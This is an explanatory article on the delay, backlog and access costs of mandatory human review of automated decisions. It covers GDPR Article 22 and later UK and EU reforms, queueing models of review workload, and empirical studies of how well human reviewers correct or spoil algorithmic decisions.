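# Delay, backlog and access costs of mandatory human review of automated decisions

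## What review rules require and the complaint against them

Mandatory human review of automated decisions is a legal requirement that a person examine, approve or make a decision that software could reach alone. Tax authorities, benefit offices, hospitals and operators of driverless vehicles all work under such rules. Supporters say the reviewer catches serious errors and gives the people affected someone to hold accountable. Critics say review makes people wait longer than necessary for money, diagnoses and services, and that some never get them. The dispute is about per-case review, in which a person examines each decision. An agency can also audit the whole system or a sample of past decisions, and these audits normally don't delay claims.

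### One claim, two offices

Suppose a tenant applies for a housing allowance at nine on a Monday morning. In the first office, software matches the tenant's stated income against tax records, compares the rent with a local ceiling and awards £90 a week. The award takes effect by two minutes past nine, and that night's payment run includes the tenant. This is a solely automated decision because it takes effect without any person considering the case.

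The second office runs the same software and has the same £90 figure on file at two minutes past nine, but the figure is only a recommendation until an official approves it. The officials are still working through earlier claims, so nobody opens the file until Thursday. The official who opens it spends fifteen minutes on it, notices that the rent on the form differs from the rent on the tenancy agreement, and writes to the landlord. The landlord replies the following Wednesday that the rent went up in spring and the form is right. The file goes back in the queue, and on Friday the official spends another ten minutes on it and approves £90 a week.

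The same award therefore took eleven days, and an official worked on it for 25 minutes of that time. The claim waited five days for an official, in two stretches, and six days for the landlord. An official who read faster would have saved the tenant a few minutes. Still, the query was sensible, because if the form had been wrong, the first office would have paid the wrong amount every week until somebody noticed, and the tenant might then have faced a demand for repayment.

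A delay cost is the loss a person suffers because a decision comes later, even if the decision is right. If the tenant misses a rent payment during those eleven days and the landlord charges a £30 late fee, the delay cost is at least £30, although the office got the award right.

A backlog is the number of cases waiting at a given moment for a person to review them. Estimating how long they will wait also requires knowing the staffing, since a large office might clear 400 files in a day while a small one might need months.

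Access cost is the loss to people who get no decision or service because human reviewers are too few or too far away. Suppose the office has two officials and closes the scheme to new applicants once it holds as many claims as they can read in a year. A household that applies the next morning gets no answer and does not appear in the backlog. An office can therefore shorten its backlog by turning people away, and anyone who judges a review rule by backlog figures alone will miss these households.

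### Where the law puts the person

The second office works under the simplest form of review rule, in which a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. Every claim has to wait for that approval, including the many that nobody would have questioned.

A stricter form reserves a legal power to a named kind of officer. Under the statute, an inspector, minister or doctor must decide, and software can prepare the papers but cannot exercise the power, however accurate it is. Disputes over whether a tax authority's computer could do an officer's job have depended on wording like this, and the UK rule that a person must evaluate each X-ray works in much the same way. The difference from simple approval matters most when an agency skips the step, because bypassing the officer may mean that it made no valid decision, whereas omitting an approval only breaks its procedure.

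Other rules require a human operator to be present while a machine works, such as a safety driver in an automated car. The service cannot run at times or in places where no operator is available, so the main burden is reduced access. There may be no backlog to measure, because nobody reviews files.

Another kind of rule requires human review only on request. The decision takes effect at once, and an official looks at it only if the person affected objects. This is not mandatory per-case review, because the law does not require every case to reach a reviewer, and most never do. Our tenant would have had the money on Monday night, and would have needed an official only to challenge a refusal or a low award. Britain's Trades Union Congress sought a right of this sort in March 2021. Its general secretary, Frances O'Grady, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce calls for cutting GDPR protections*,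 wanted every worker to have the right to have a human manager review an AI decision.

Some laws combine the forms and require human review only for adverse decisions, meaning those that refuse, reduce, suspend or penalise. Favourable decisions can then be issued without waiting for review.

### What Article 22 restricts

Much of the argument in Europe has centred on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018 and that Britain kept in a domestic version after Brexit. Article 22 does not require a person to check every automated decision, though it is easy to misread that way.

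Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit or a mortgage would normally count, but recommending a film would not. Under Article 22(2), the restriction does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to offer at least human intervention, a chance to put one's point of view and a way to contest the decision. Article 22(4) sets tighter conditions for sensitive information such as health data.

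A bank that wants software to decide loan applications therefore has two options. It can have a reviewer with real influence consider each decision, so that the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Or it can rely on the contract or consent exception, let the software decide, and provide human review to customers who ask for it. Only the first option is per-case review, and a bank that uses it has chosen to. A benefit office like our first one would rely on the remaining exception, a law that authorises automated awards.

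It is less clear how much a reviewer must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. In late 2021 the law firm HSF Kramer listed this among several open questions, along with whether the decision happens when software produces a score or when someone uses it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed the second question in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The court also treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the individual invokes it.

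HSF Kramer also thought that the article had less impact than its drafters may have hoped, perhaps because claimants were reluctant to pay to find out what its terms meant. A rule that few people enforce may impose little burden, but uncertainty about what the article allows may also lead a cautious firm to keep a clerk in the process or leave a task unautomated.

### The complaint of 2021 and the replies

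Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked three Conservative MPs, Iain Duncan Smith, Theresa Villiers and George Freeman, how Britain could use its regulatory freedom after Brexit. Their *Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform independent report* (TIGRR, 2021), published on 16 June, argued that Article 22 makes it "burdensome, costly and impractical" for organisations to automate routine processes with AI.

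The taskforce's reason is narrower than the phrase suggests. It wrote that an organisation that automates must also run a manual process for individuals who opt out. This is a complaint about the overhead of review on request, which falls first on employers and shareholders. The taskforce's paragraphs on Article 22 do not mention anyone waiting for a payment. Where human approval is compulsory, the stronger argument concerns delay and access, and it has to rest on other sources.

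TIGRR also argued that human review does not guarantee good decisions, since many decisions that pass through a person are still wrong, biased or impossible to explain, and that the law often forbids automated decisions that would be better than human ones. The first claim is hard to dispute. The second needs more care, because Article 22 permits a good deal of automation through its exceptions, and the organisation has to work out whether one of them applies.

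The taskforce's preferred remedy was to delete Article 22 and ask instead whether automated profiling serves a legitimate or public interest, with guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator. If ministers found deletion too radical, the taskforce said they should at least permit automated decisions and remove the human review of them. Even this fallback was far-reaching, because it would have removed the review that a person with a grievance can ask for.

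Elizabeth Denham, then in her last weeks as Information Commissioner, called the proposals a "step backwards", HSF Kramer reported. In its formal response to the government's consultation, the ICO said that removing the right to human review was not in people's interests and would probably reduce trust in AI. It suggested considering whether Article 22 should also cover partly automated decisions, because software now shapes so many decisions that people nominally make. This would have covered officials who approve whatever the software recommends. It would also have brought many more cases under the rule, and HSF Kramer's summary of the ICO's proposal gives no estimate of the extra work.

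Civil society groups mostly based their arguments on accountability. Gemma Galdon Clavell, director of the algorithm-auditing consultancy Eticas, told Computer Weekly that human oversight in practice is mainly about accountability and liability. When an automated decision goes wrong, she said, the people it hurts struggle to get redress, and it is hard to establish who is legally liable. On this view, the human reviewer is there partly to represent the body that must take responsibility. Galdon Clavell conceded that reviewers sometimes reintroduce bias, which she blamed on poor practice in how people and software interact. *TIGRR Warning*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon, similarly objected that the taskforce had overlooked the accountability gap that Article 22 exists to fill, and would probably widen it.

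Public Law Project (2021), a British legal charity, was more concerned about mistakes. Its research fellow Tatiana Kazim argued that without Article 22, harmful errors could go unnoticed, including incorrect or discriminatory data entered into the system. This assumes that the reviewer would notice the bad data, but an official working from the same faulty record as the software may well miss it.

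Much of this dispute is empirical. Whether a manual process for objectors costs more than automation saves depends on how many people object and how long each objection takes, and a bank or benefit office can count both. One can also measure how long claimants wait, how many never get a decision, and whether software or officials make more mistakes on the same files. The ICO's forecast about trust and Public Law Project's about unnoticed errors are also empirical claims. TIGRR offered little evidence on any of these points. Its data protection chapter cites a survey by the company DataGrail in which 49% of business decision makers reported spending more than ten working days a year on GDPR compliance, but the survey covers the entire regulation and doesn't isolate Article 22. The chapter also cites a study in which an algorithm beat dermatologists at recognising skin cancer from images, which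 is evidence about accuracy in one task but not about the cost of a review rule.

The remaining questions are about values, so measurement can't settle them. One is whether a refused claimant deserves a human being who will answer for the refusal, even when the software errs less often than the human, or can reasonably demand only accuracy. Another is how many tenants may wait eleven days to spare one tenant a wrongful refusal. Calling review "burdensome" combines a claim about the size of the burden, which could be measured, with a judgment about whether the protection is worth it.

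### What has changed since

The UK Parliament eventually followed about half of the taskforce's advice. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now use software alone to make significant decisions on most lawful grounds, not just under the old exceptions for contract, legal authority or explicit consent. Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data. An office could therefore automate our tenant's claim, which depends on income and rent, far more easily than a disability claim full of medical records.

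The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as such involvement. A signature from someone who never looked at the case should not count. Parliament did not adopt the ICO's idea of covering partly automated decisions.

Under the Act, an organisation that lets software take a significant decision must still tell the person about it, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they want it. The manual process that TIGRR called burdensome therefore remains. The Act did remove the need to qualify for an exception before automating, which should matter most to firms that had kept a reviewer only to stay clear of Article 22.

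The EU has gone back and forth on the text of Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital laws. The proposal would have recast the right as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also have let companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the same decision. A lender, for example, can nearly always hire clerks to decide, so the exception is of very little use to it if that possibility makes automation "unnecessary".

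European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. EDRi (2026) warned that human intervention risked becoming a formality. By March 2026 a first compromise draft was circulating in the Council, where the member states negotiate. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22.

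Amendments to Article 22 had returned by May. The Presidency draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, restores the language of a right and provides for human intervention on request in contract and consent cases. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also highlights the restated right in the draft's preamble. The draft was a working text for delegations, so its wording was not settled.

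The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced it the same day. Talks with the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament has its own position, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that this should happen in February. Every line can still change until the institutions reach a deal, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) pointed out. The part of the Omnibus that has been in force since July concerns deadlines in the AI Act, a separate law, so Article 22 still applies in the EU in its original wording at the end of 2026. Laws that reserve a particular decision for an officer or a clinician are separate from Article 22, and cases under those laws will still wait for a person whichever version the negotiators choose.

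## How a review step produces a queue

Cases can queue for two reasons. The office may have too few reviewers, so more cases arrive each week than they can clear and the backlog keeps growing. Or it may have enough reviewers on average, but cases arrive irregularly and some take far longer than others, so a backlog forms temporarily and clears later. Where a review takes about ten minutes, a lasting shortage can delay a case by weeks, while irregularity usually delays it by minutes or hours.

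### A lasting shortage

Suppose a benefit office receives 10,000 claims a week and the law requires an official to approve each one. Its 50 officials can each approve 190 claims a week, or 9,500 in total. The backlog therefore grows by 500 claims a week and reaches 26,000 after a year. Someone who applies then will wait about 2.7 weeks while the officials work through those 26,000 claims at 9,500 a week.

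This calculation rests on Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. The average number of cases in a system equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average time a case spends there. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that this is true because a case in the queue adds to the queue's length and accumulates waiting time at the same moment. The law therefore holds over any finite period, even if arrivals fluctuate, and regardless of the order in which officials take the files. But it describes what has already happened, so the 2.7 weeks is a good forecast only if the officials keep up their pace and take the oldest claims first.

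Annual averages can hide how long waits have become. The backlog in this office averages 13,000 claims over the year, and 10,000 claims arrive each week, so by Little's law the average wait up to the year's end is 1.3 weeks. But a claimant who applies in the last week faces a wait twice as long.

A backlog also remains after the staff shortage that caused it ends. If arrivals fell to 9,500 a week in the second year, the office would have exactly enough staff to handle new claims, but 26,000 claims would still be waiting and each new claimant would wait 2.7 weeks. A long wait is therefore poor evidence of a current staff shortage.

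Suppose that parliament exempts the simplest claims after that first year, so that only 6,000 a week need an official. The same staff can now clear 3,500 more claims each week than arrive, and the backlog disappears in about 7.4 weeks. If the exemption also covers claims already in the queue, and the same 40% of them qualify, clearing the backlog takes about 4.5 weeks.

### Irregular arrivals and uneven cases

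An office with enough staff still keeps people waiting, because reviewers can't save idle time for later. If no cases arrive between nine and ten and then six arrive together, the sixth waits for the other five even though reviewers were idle for the previous hour.

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average wait before a review begins when there is one reviewer and cases arrive at random, independently of each other.

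wait = u/(1 − u) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean handling time

Here u is utilisation, the share of the reviewer's available time that incoming cases take up, and c measures the spread of handling times as their standard deviation divided by their mean. If every case takes ten minutes, c is 0. When the average is still ten minutes but c is 1, most cases take less than that and a few take half an hour or more.

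Suppose reviews average ten minutes and c = 1. At 80% utilisation the first factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the second is 1, so the average wait is 40 minutes. At 95% the first factor is 19 and the wait is 190 minutes. The wait is nearly five times as long, although the reviewer is only a little busier, because the reviewer now has three spare minutes an hour to clear a backlog instead of twelve. More uniform cases would also shorten the wait. If every review took exactly ten minutes, both waits would halve.

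Real arrivals are often more clustered than the formula assumes, because a factory closure or a filing deadline can bring in hundreds of claims at once. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) describes a standard correction, the Kingman approximation, which replaces the 1 in (1 + c²) with a measure of how clustered arrivals are. If that measure is 4, the 190 minutes become 475.

Sharing a queue shortens the wait. If ten reviewers drew on a single queue and each was still busy 95% of the time, the average case would wait about 17 minutes under otherwise similar assumptions, because a long case would hold up only one of the ten. Irregularity therefore matters most where the law or the subject limits review to one or two specialists. In a benefit office with 50 interchangeable officials, a wait of several weeks almost certainly comes from a past or present shortage of capacity.

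### The delay one review passes on

A review also lengthens the wait of the cases behind it. Jacobovic and Mandjes (2022), in *Externalities in queues as stochastic processes*, studied this effect for a single server who takes customers in order of arrival. They define it as the total waiting time the other customers would save if one customer no longer needed the server. For a review of average length and c = 1, the formula they take from earlier work for the average effect simplifies to u(1 + u)/(2(1 − u)²) × mean handling time. Because 1 − u is squared, this total rises even faster with u than the wait for a single case does.

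| Utilisation | Average wait for a case | Total delay one ten-minute review imposes on others |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 3 hours |
| 90% | 90 minutes | about 14 hours |
| 95% | 190 minutes | about 62 hours |

The extra review delays any one case by at most ten minutes. But when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, there is so little free time to absorb the delay that it carries over to hundreds of later cases.

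A review can delay later cases even if nobody is waiting when it starts. Jacobovic and Mandjes give the example of an emergency-room bed kept for strokes and heart attacks. If a less urgent patient takes the bed while it is empty, several urgent patients may arrive a minute later and find it occupied. Similarly, a reviewer who opens a routine file during a lull may still be reading it when the next rush begins.

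Research on when software should pass a case to a person often leaves out the cost of waiting for review. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026), for example, assigns the same cost to every case sent to an expert and does not model a queue. This is reasonable if an agency can always buy another review from a contractor, but it understates the cost of a review in a busy week if the review team is a fixed size.

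### Faster drafts and errors that return

Software that gives officials a finished draft may not shorten the queue, even if it reduces the average time they spend on each task. Bartolucci and Vivo show this with a model in which a person either does a task from scratch or checks a draft that software has produced. Checking catches some errors, but others come back as complaints or corrections, which the same team has to handle. The human time for a software-assisted task is therefore the checking time plus, in a minority of cases, a long stretch of rework. This rework can make task times more variable even as the average falls, and waiting times depend on both the average and the variability.

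In the paper's illustration, tasks take an hour by hand and vary little (c² = 0.10). With the software, checking a draft takes half an hour, but in 15% of cases an error escapes and causes rework, so the average is 51 minutes and c² is 1.25. If one task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives a wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with the software, even though the software saves nine minutes a task. If nine tasks arrive every ten hours, the wait is almost five hours by hand and just over three with the software. The software gives the shorter wait once more than about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour.

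The general condition for software to shorten the wait, when the team could keep up either way, is:

(1 + c² with software)/(1 + c² by hand) < (mean time by hand/mean time with software)² × (1 − u with software)/(1 − u by hand)

The left side is the increase in unpredictability. The right side is the extra unpredictability that the time savings can offset, which grows as the manual office approaches full capacity. An office with spare capacity therefore has more reason to worry about occasional disasters than one near its limit, where any reduction in average workload is valuable.

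If an office's backlog is already growing, software can stop the growth only if checking and expected rework take less time than doing the job by hand, and only if the office uses the software on enough of its cases. Suppose the benefit office that receives 10,000 claims and can process 9,500 adopted software that cut the human time per claim by 15%, including rework. It would have to use the software on more than a third of its claims to stop the backlog from growing.

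Bartolucci and Vivo warn that these sums are easy to get wrong because someone else may have to do the rework. If a wrongly refused claimant appeals to a tribunal, the benefit office records a quick, cheap decision while the tribunal's queue grows. An agency would need to follow cases for months after the decision to know whether its software had saved time or moved the work elsewhere.

The numbers in this model are illustrative, not measurements from a working office. The model treats all reviewers as one pool and counts rework as part of the original task, although an appeal may return much later, when the office is busier or quieter. It also leaves out how claimants react to waiting. Some give up, while others telephone or apply again, which adds work. Still, the mechanism requires only occasional errors that take a long time to fix, and many agencies have those.

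### Why busy reviewers check less

The same model includes a reviewer who can choose how closely to check each draft. A longer check catches more errors but holds up the cases behind it. If reviewers weigh the two sensibly, they skip any draft whose estimated risk of error falls below

(delay cost of a unit of reviewer time)/(rate at which checking removes errors × loss from a missed error)

A review threshold is the estimated risk above which a reviewer reads a draft decision. When the queue lengthens, the threshold rises and reviewers pass more drafts unread. They also spend less time on the risky drafts they still open.

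In one example, Bartolucci and Vivo keep the arrival rate fixed but make risky drafts more common. Those drafts take longer to check and cause more rework, so the team gets busier, and the threshold for checking a draft rises from about an 11% chance of error to 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of error would be checked in the first case but not in the second, even though risky drafts are more common there.

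Psychologists usually attribute weak checking to complacency, where people stop looking hard at a machine that is nearly always right. In this model, a perfectly alert reviewer who cares about the people in the queue behaves in much the same way. If the queue explains weak checking in a given office, telling reviewers to concentrate will achieve little while the queue stays long. The model isn't enough to establish which explanation fits real reviewers, and both may apply.

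### A price that rises with the backlog

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, put the choice in the hands of a manager who decides, as each case arrives, whether software may settle it or a person must. The best policy in their model sends a case to a person only if

expected cost of a software error ≥ fee for the review + extra future cost of having one more case in the queue

They call the last term the shadow price of capacity, which is the value of a slot in the queue even though nobody pays for it. They show that it never falls, and generally rises, as the backlog grows. It makes sense to have people review mildly doubtful cases when the queue is empty, but when it is long, the manager should let software decide those cases and save the reviewers for the worst ones. The usual practice is to set one cut-off and keep it regardless of the backlog.

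Wang and Rachev also allow the software's reliability to vary, for instance because the cases change and the software has not adapted. When reliability drops, more cases need a person, which lengthens the queue and means each further review adds more delay. They find that the manager should still send more cases to people in such a period, provided the extra risk from the software outweighs the extra delay.

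Their most important result for review rules is that this flexibility has a limit. Suppose an agency will not let software settle cases above a certain risk. Its reviewers must handle all of those cases, and if the long-run average workload exceeds their capacity, no policy can maintain the safety standard and keep the queue from growing without limit. Imagine reviewers who can handle 7,000 cases a week. In normal weeks 6,000 cases are too risky to leave to software, and in weeks when the software is malfunctioning all 10,000 are. If bad weeks make up a fifth of the year, the average is 6,800 and the agency can cope. If they make up three-tenths, the average is 7,200 and the backlog will keep growing over time unless the agency relaxes its standard.

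This is also a model, and it assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, which makes human review look better than it is. Wang and Rachev's simulation of a content-moderation team deserves less weight than their theorems, because it sets the team's capacity at 7.5 cases a minute, although five reviewers handling 1.2 each can manage only 6. In that simulation, the flexible policy's costs are 55% below those of a fixed cut-off. The basic limit doesn't depend on the capacity figure, since the queue will grow if a team keeps receiving more cases than it clears.

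### What a mandate rules out

In both models, busy offices limit their workload by raising the review threshold. A law that requires a person to review every case fixes that threshold at zero, so the office must review the entire flow of cases. If it must also accept every application, it can deal with overload only by adding staff, letting the queue grow, or spending less time on each case.

Advice written for private firms assumes more freedom than a benefit office has under a review mandate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. It may also leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. The benefit office cannot leave simple claims to software,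 and it cannot reasonably put low-priority claims on hold.

Shorter reviews are tempting because they need no extra budget and cause no visible delay. In the office that receives 10,000 claims and can review 9,500, officials spend ten minutes on each claim. At nine and a half minutes they would keep pace with arrivals, and at nine they would clear the backlog of 26,000 in about 47 weeks. The waiting-time statistics would improve, and an official would still approve every file.

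Later corrections may cancel out some of that improvement. Saving half a minute on each of 10,000 claims a week frees about 83 hours. If reviewers miss 83 more errors a week as a result, fewer than one per hundred claims, and each takes an hour to correct, the corrections use up the entire saving. This calculation leaves out the harm to the claimants.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence from patent offices. When a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and fewer of those patents are valid on average. Patent examination takes longer and involves more searching than approving a benefit claim, so the effect may differ in size for benefit claims. But the evidence does show that experienced professionals' work gets worse when they have less time per case.

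Naito also points out that oversight rules such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act specify what reviewers must do but not how their capacity should keep up with the workload. A legislature that requires a reviewer to sign off on every file without funding the time this takes in practice leaves managers to choose between delay and haste. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests detecting haste by tracking how long reviewers spend on each item and planting known errors among the cases to see how many they catch.

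### Whether hiring solves it

Hiring more reviewers is largely the right response for the overloaded benefit office, but it takes more people than the weekly shortfall suggests. Three extra officials would bring capacity to 10,070 claims a week, enough to stop the backlog growing, but with only 70 reviews a week to spare, they would need about seven years to clear the 26,000 claims already waiting. Ten extra officials would clear them in under 19 weeks. If recruitment and training took six months, another 13,000 claims would join the backlog first, and the ten officials would then need 28 weeks.

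Once the backlog had gone, the office could run with far fewer than ten extra officials. With 54 officials sharing one queue, utilisation would be about 97% and the average wait under eight minutes, if cases arrived at random rather than in waves. Overtime or temporary staff might therefore be the cheapest remedy for an old backlog.

Waits are harder to reduce when only one specialist does the reviews. Hiring a second to work alongside the one who is busy 95% of the time would cut the average wait from 190 minutes to about three. But each would then be idle for more than half the day, which a finance department may not accept, and for some kinds of review there may be nobody to hire.

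Naito's objection to hiring is that if the work grows by a fixed percentage each year while hiring adds a fixed number of reviewers, the work must eventually exceed what they can handle. With 30% annual growth, a one-off doubling of staff would be enough for only 2.6 years. The strength of this argument depends on whether hiring can also grow by a percentage and whether the work really grows that fast. Naito reports that patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure, which the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. One month is weak evidence of a trend, but anyone can file a patent application, and AI has made them cheaper to write.

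Naito accepts that more reviewers and better tools may keep up with demand where an institution controls its own caseload, as with diagnosis by a fixed medical staff. A benefit office doesn't control how many people apply, but population and eligibility rules limit the number. The number of tenants who qualify for a housing allowance, for example, does not grow by 30% a year. Objections and appeals could grow faster if software makes them easy to write, so hiring may be a lasting solution for first decisions but work less well for challenges to them.

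It is also difficult to plan how many reviewers to hire when asking for one is optional. Zhou, Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity*, modelled automated work in which software that has failed can attempt its own repair or wait for an expert's diagnosis. In their simulations, the software made more requests for diagnosis before attempting any repair when the expert team was larger. Their theory also allows the reverse, because software can risk trying its own repair first if an expert will probably be free when that repair fails. Past requests reflect how hard it was to get an expert at the time, so they are a poor guide to demand after the team has grown. When review is mandatory, the number of first reviews follows the number of claims and is easier to forecast. But those reviewers still choose whether to refer a claim to a senior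 specialist. Officials who had stopped referring doubtful claims because the specialist took a month may start again once a second specialist arrives.

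## What reviewers catch, miss and get wrong

Hiring more reviewers shortens the wait, but any wait is hard to justify unless review improves the decisions or does some other good. A reviewer can correct the software's errors or miss them, and can confirm its correct decisions or replace them with wrong ones.

### Why the override rate is not enough

An override is any change a reviewer makes to the machine's decision, so an override rate counts both errors the reviewer corrected and correct decisions the reviewer made wrong. Suppose software decides 10,000 claims in each of two offices and gets 500 wrong in each. Officials in each office override 400 decisions, or 4%.

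| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 350 | 100 |
| Errors passed | 150 | 400 |
| Correct decisions confirmed | 9,450 | 9,200 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 50 | 300 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 200 | 700 |

Review removes 300 errors in Office A and adds 200 in Office B. A very low override rate is hard to interpret, because the software may nearly always be right or reviewers may not really be checking.

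*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise argues that a test of how well people work with AI has to measure both how often they catch AI errors and how often they leave correct output alone. To measure this, an agency needs the right answer from a source other than the software and the reviewer, such as a later investigation. It also has to check decisions the reviewers left unchanged, because those include the errors they missed.

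Review reduces the number of errors only if

software's error rate × share of errors corrected > (1 − software's error rate) × share of correct decisions spoiled

Suppose officials correct 60% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct decisions. If the software gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, they correct 300 errors and introduce 95. If a better version gets only 100 wrong, they correct 60 and introduce 99, so review adds 39 errors overall. These totals ignore how serious each error is. Correcting 60 wrongful refusals could easily do more good than 99 small overpayments do harm.

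### Hotline workers and a faulty risk score

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from a software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, the county gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from county records. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without investigating.

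Because of the fault, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw a score too high or too low. Most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did. Their data covered 27,575 records, one for each child, from 11,802 referrals between January 2015 and December 2017. They left out calls the county was legally required to investigate, because workers had no choice about those.

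Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, and around 30% of the others. The investigators' later decisions suggest this was good judgment. Of the families they investigated in that score range, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all calls with the high-risk flag for investigation. They also sent 57% of the calls flagged by mistake, although what the caller said may have justified some of those investigations. Below the highest band of scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no such clear pattern of workers discounting scores that were too high.

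The workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had heard the call, could look up the correct records, and had learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. The score was also only advice, which may encourage more independent thought than being asked to approve a finished decision. The study was retrospective, so it couldn't show which of these conditions mattered. An official who sees only the software's summary and an "approve" button might do much worse.

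### The case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) compared the assumptions in 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect of them. Reviewers often follow an algorithm's bad advice (automation bias), which lets errors pass. They also reject good advice, which replaces correct decisions with wrong ones.

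Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, have often detained defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing. It is harder to say how many of those overrides were mistakes, because a judge may properly consider facts that the score leaves out. But judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is hard to defend as better use of the facts.

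Green acknowledged the Allegheny result but thought most of the evidence pointed the other way. Green also criticised guidance from European and British regulators under which a decision may count as solely automated if the human reviewer agrees with the software too often. Offices A and B would do equally well on that test, and an official could pass it by changing correct decisions.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. An agency considering whether to drop a review step should compare the reviewed decisions with the software's own, which are what it would get without the reviewer.

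The result depended heavily on whether people or the software were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the software was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, software spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and people using the software with 69%. When the task was to identify birds, the software again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the software. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the software's advice is wrong.

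A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, so the arrangement resembles review. But the participants included doctors, students and online crowdworkers, and most researchers created their own tasks and software. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how well an experienced benefits official would handle a real claimant's file.

Radiologists are more like that official, because they make consequential judgments for a living. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which inexperienced readers of mammograms were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. They corrected about a fifth of the AI's errors and replaced about a fifth of its correct answers with wrong ones. At those rates, their review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than half the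 time.

Radiologists using AI did better in MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists, and had 44% less reading to do. But the trial had no group in which the software read alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

### What studies of newer models add

Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis predate chatbots that can reason through a case in ordinary language. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial of such a chatbot, tested physicians on written cases. As Sánchez recounts, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians used the model as an optional aid and were not approving its answers, but the 16-point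 gap between their score and GPT-4's shows how much of a system's accuracy can be lost when a person has the final say.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The new analysis covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second gap is larger than the 0.23 found in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. The pattern has persisted with newer models, but it is too early to say that it has become worse.

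The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which may be because both did the whole task in other studies. This suggests having an official telephone the landlord about a disputed rent, for example, instead of repeating arithmetic the software has already done. But the comparison is between different experiments, so something else about the tasks may explain the difference.

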